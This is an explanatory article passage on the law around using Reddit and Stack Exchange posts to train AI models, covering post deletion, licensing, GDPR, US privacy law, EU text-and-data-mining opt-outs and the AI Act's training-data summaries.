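Reddit tells users they can delete their posts, and it expects companies that license its data to remove deleted posts too. It offers licensees a service that notifies them of deletions. Reddit says in its complaint against Anthropic that a company without a licence gets no such notice and has no duty to act on one.

Reddit's argument that licensing protects users who delete their posts is one of its better ones, but licensing solves only part of the problem. A licensee can remove a deleted post from its database and stop showing it in answers, but can't easily remove what a finished model learned from it. Open corpora also retain deleted posts. Pushshift copied many posts soon after they appeared, so its files include posts that users later deleted, and researchers who downloaded those files have no automatic way to find out which posts were deleted. Users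 grant Reddit an irrevocable licence, so the promise of deletion depends more on Reddit's policies and contracts than on copyright.

Stack Exchange gives authors less control. Its CC BY-SA license is also irrevocable, so deleting an answer doesn't cancel the rights of people who already have a copy. An author can ask for her name to be removed from the text, and the site can disconnect a post from its author's account.

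Privacy law gives Europeans stronger rights. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include a public post under a pseudonym if other details reveal who wrote it. Developers need a legal basis for using such information, and most rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their purpose against the person's rights. People can object to this use and, in some circumstances, demand that their data be erased. Posts about health, such as those on r/AskDocs, get extra protection unless the writer has clearly made the information public.

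In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the developer can show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. It also said that unlawful training could affect whether others may lawfully use the model. However, in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults, partly because users could opt out. A forum that gave its users notice and a chance to object could probably make a similar case, but a scraper that has no contact with the authors would find it harder.

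American users have little privacy protection for their public posts. California's privacy law, one of the strictest in the country, does not cover information that people have made public. In 2024, shortly before Reddit went public, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into the company's sale of user content for AI training. The agency has not announced any result.

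### The European right to opt out

The EU has no general equivalent of fair use, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Research organisations can copy works they have lawful access to for scientific research, and authors can't opt out. Anyone else can copy lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial AI training, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. For text published online, the reservation should be machine-readable.

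Forum posts don't fit this system well. The directive lets the rightholder decide whether to reserve text-mining rights, and for most posts the rightholder is the person who wrote them. Reddit users have no practical way to attach a machine-readable notice to a single comment. Reddit can block crawlers across the whole site, but it owns almost none of the text. A court would have to decide whether users let Reddit make the choice for them when they accepted its terms. Stack Exchange answers are under Creative Commons licences, and Creative Commons says that choosing one of its licences doesn't reserve text-mining rights. Unless someone else makes a valid reservation for the authors, European law may let a company train on their answers without crediting them.

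Courts are still working out what counts as machine-readable. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who relied on a notice in a photo agency's terms. The notice was written in ordinary sentences, and the court wasn't persuaded that software in 2021 could have read it reliably. Language models can now read such a notice easily, so the same wording might be enough today.

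Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must name the top tenth of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of text. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. These summaries may show whether a company scraped Reddit or Stack Overflow heavily, but not how much weight it gave to their posts in training.
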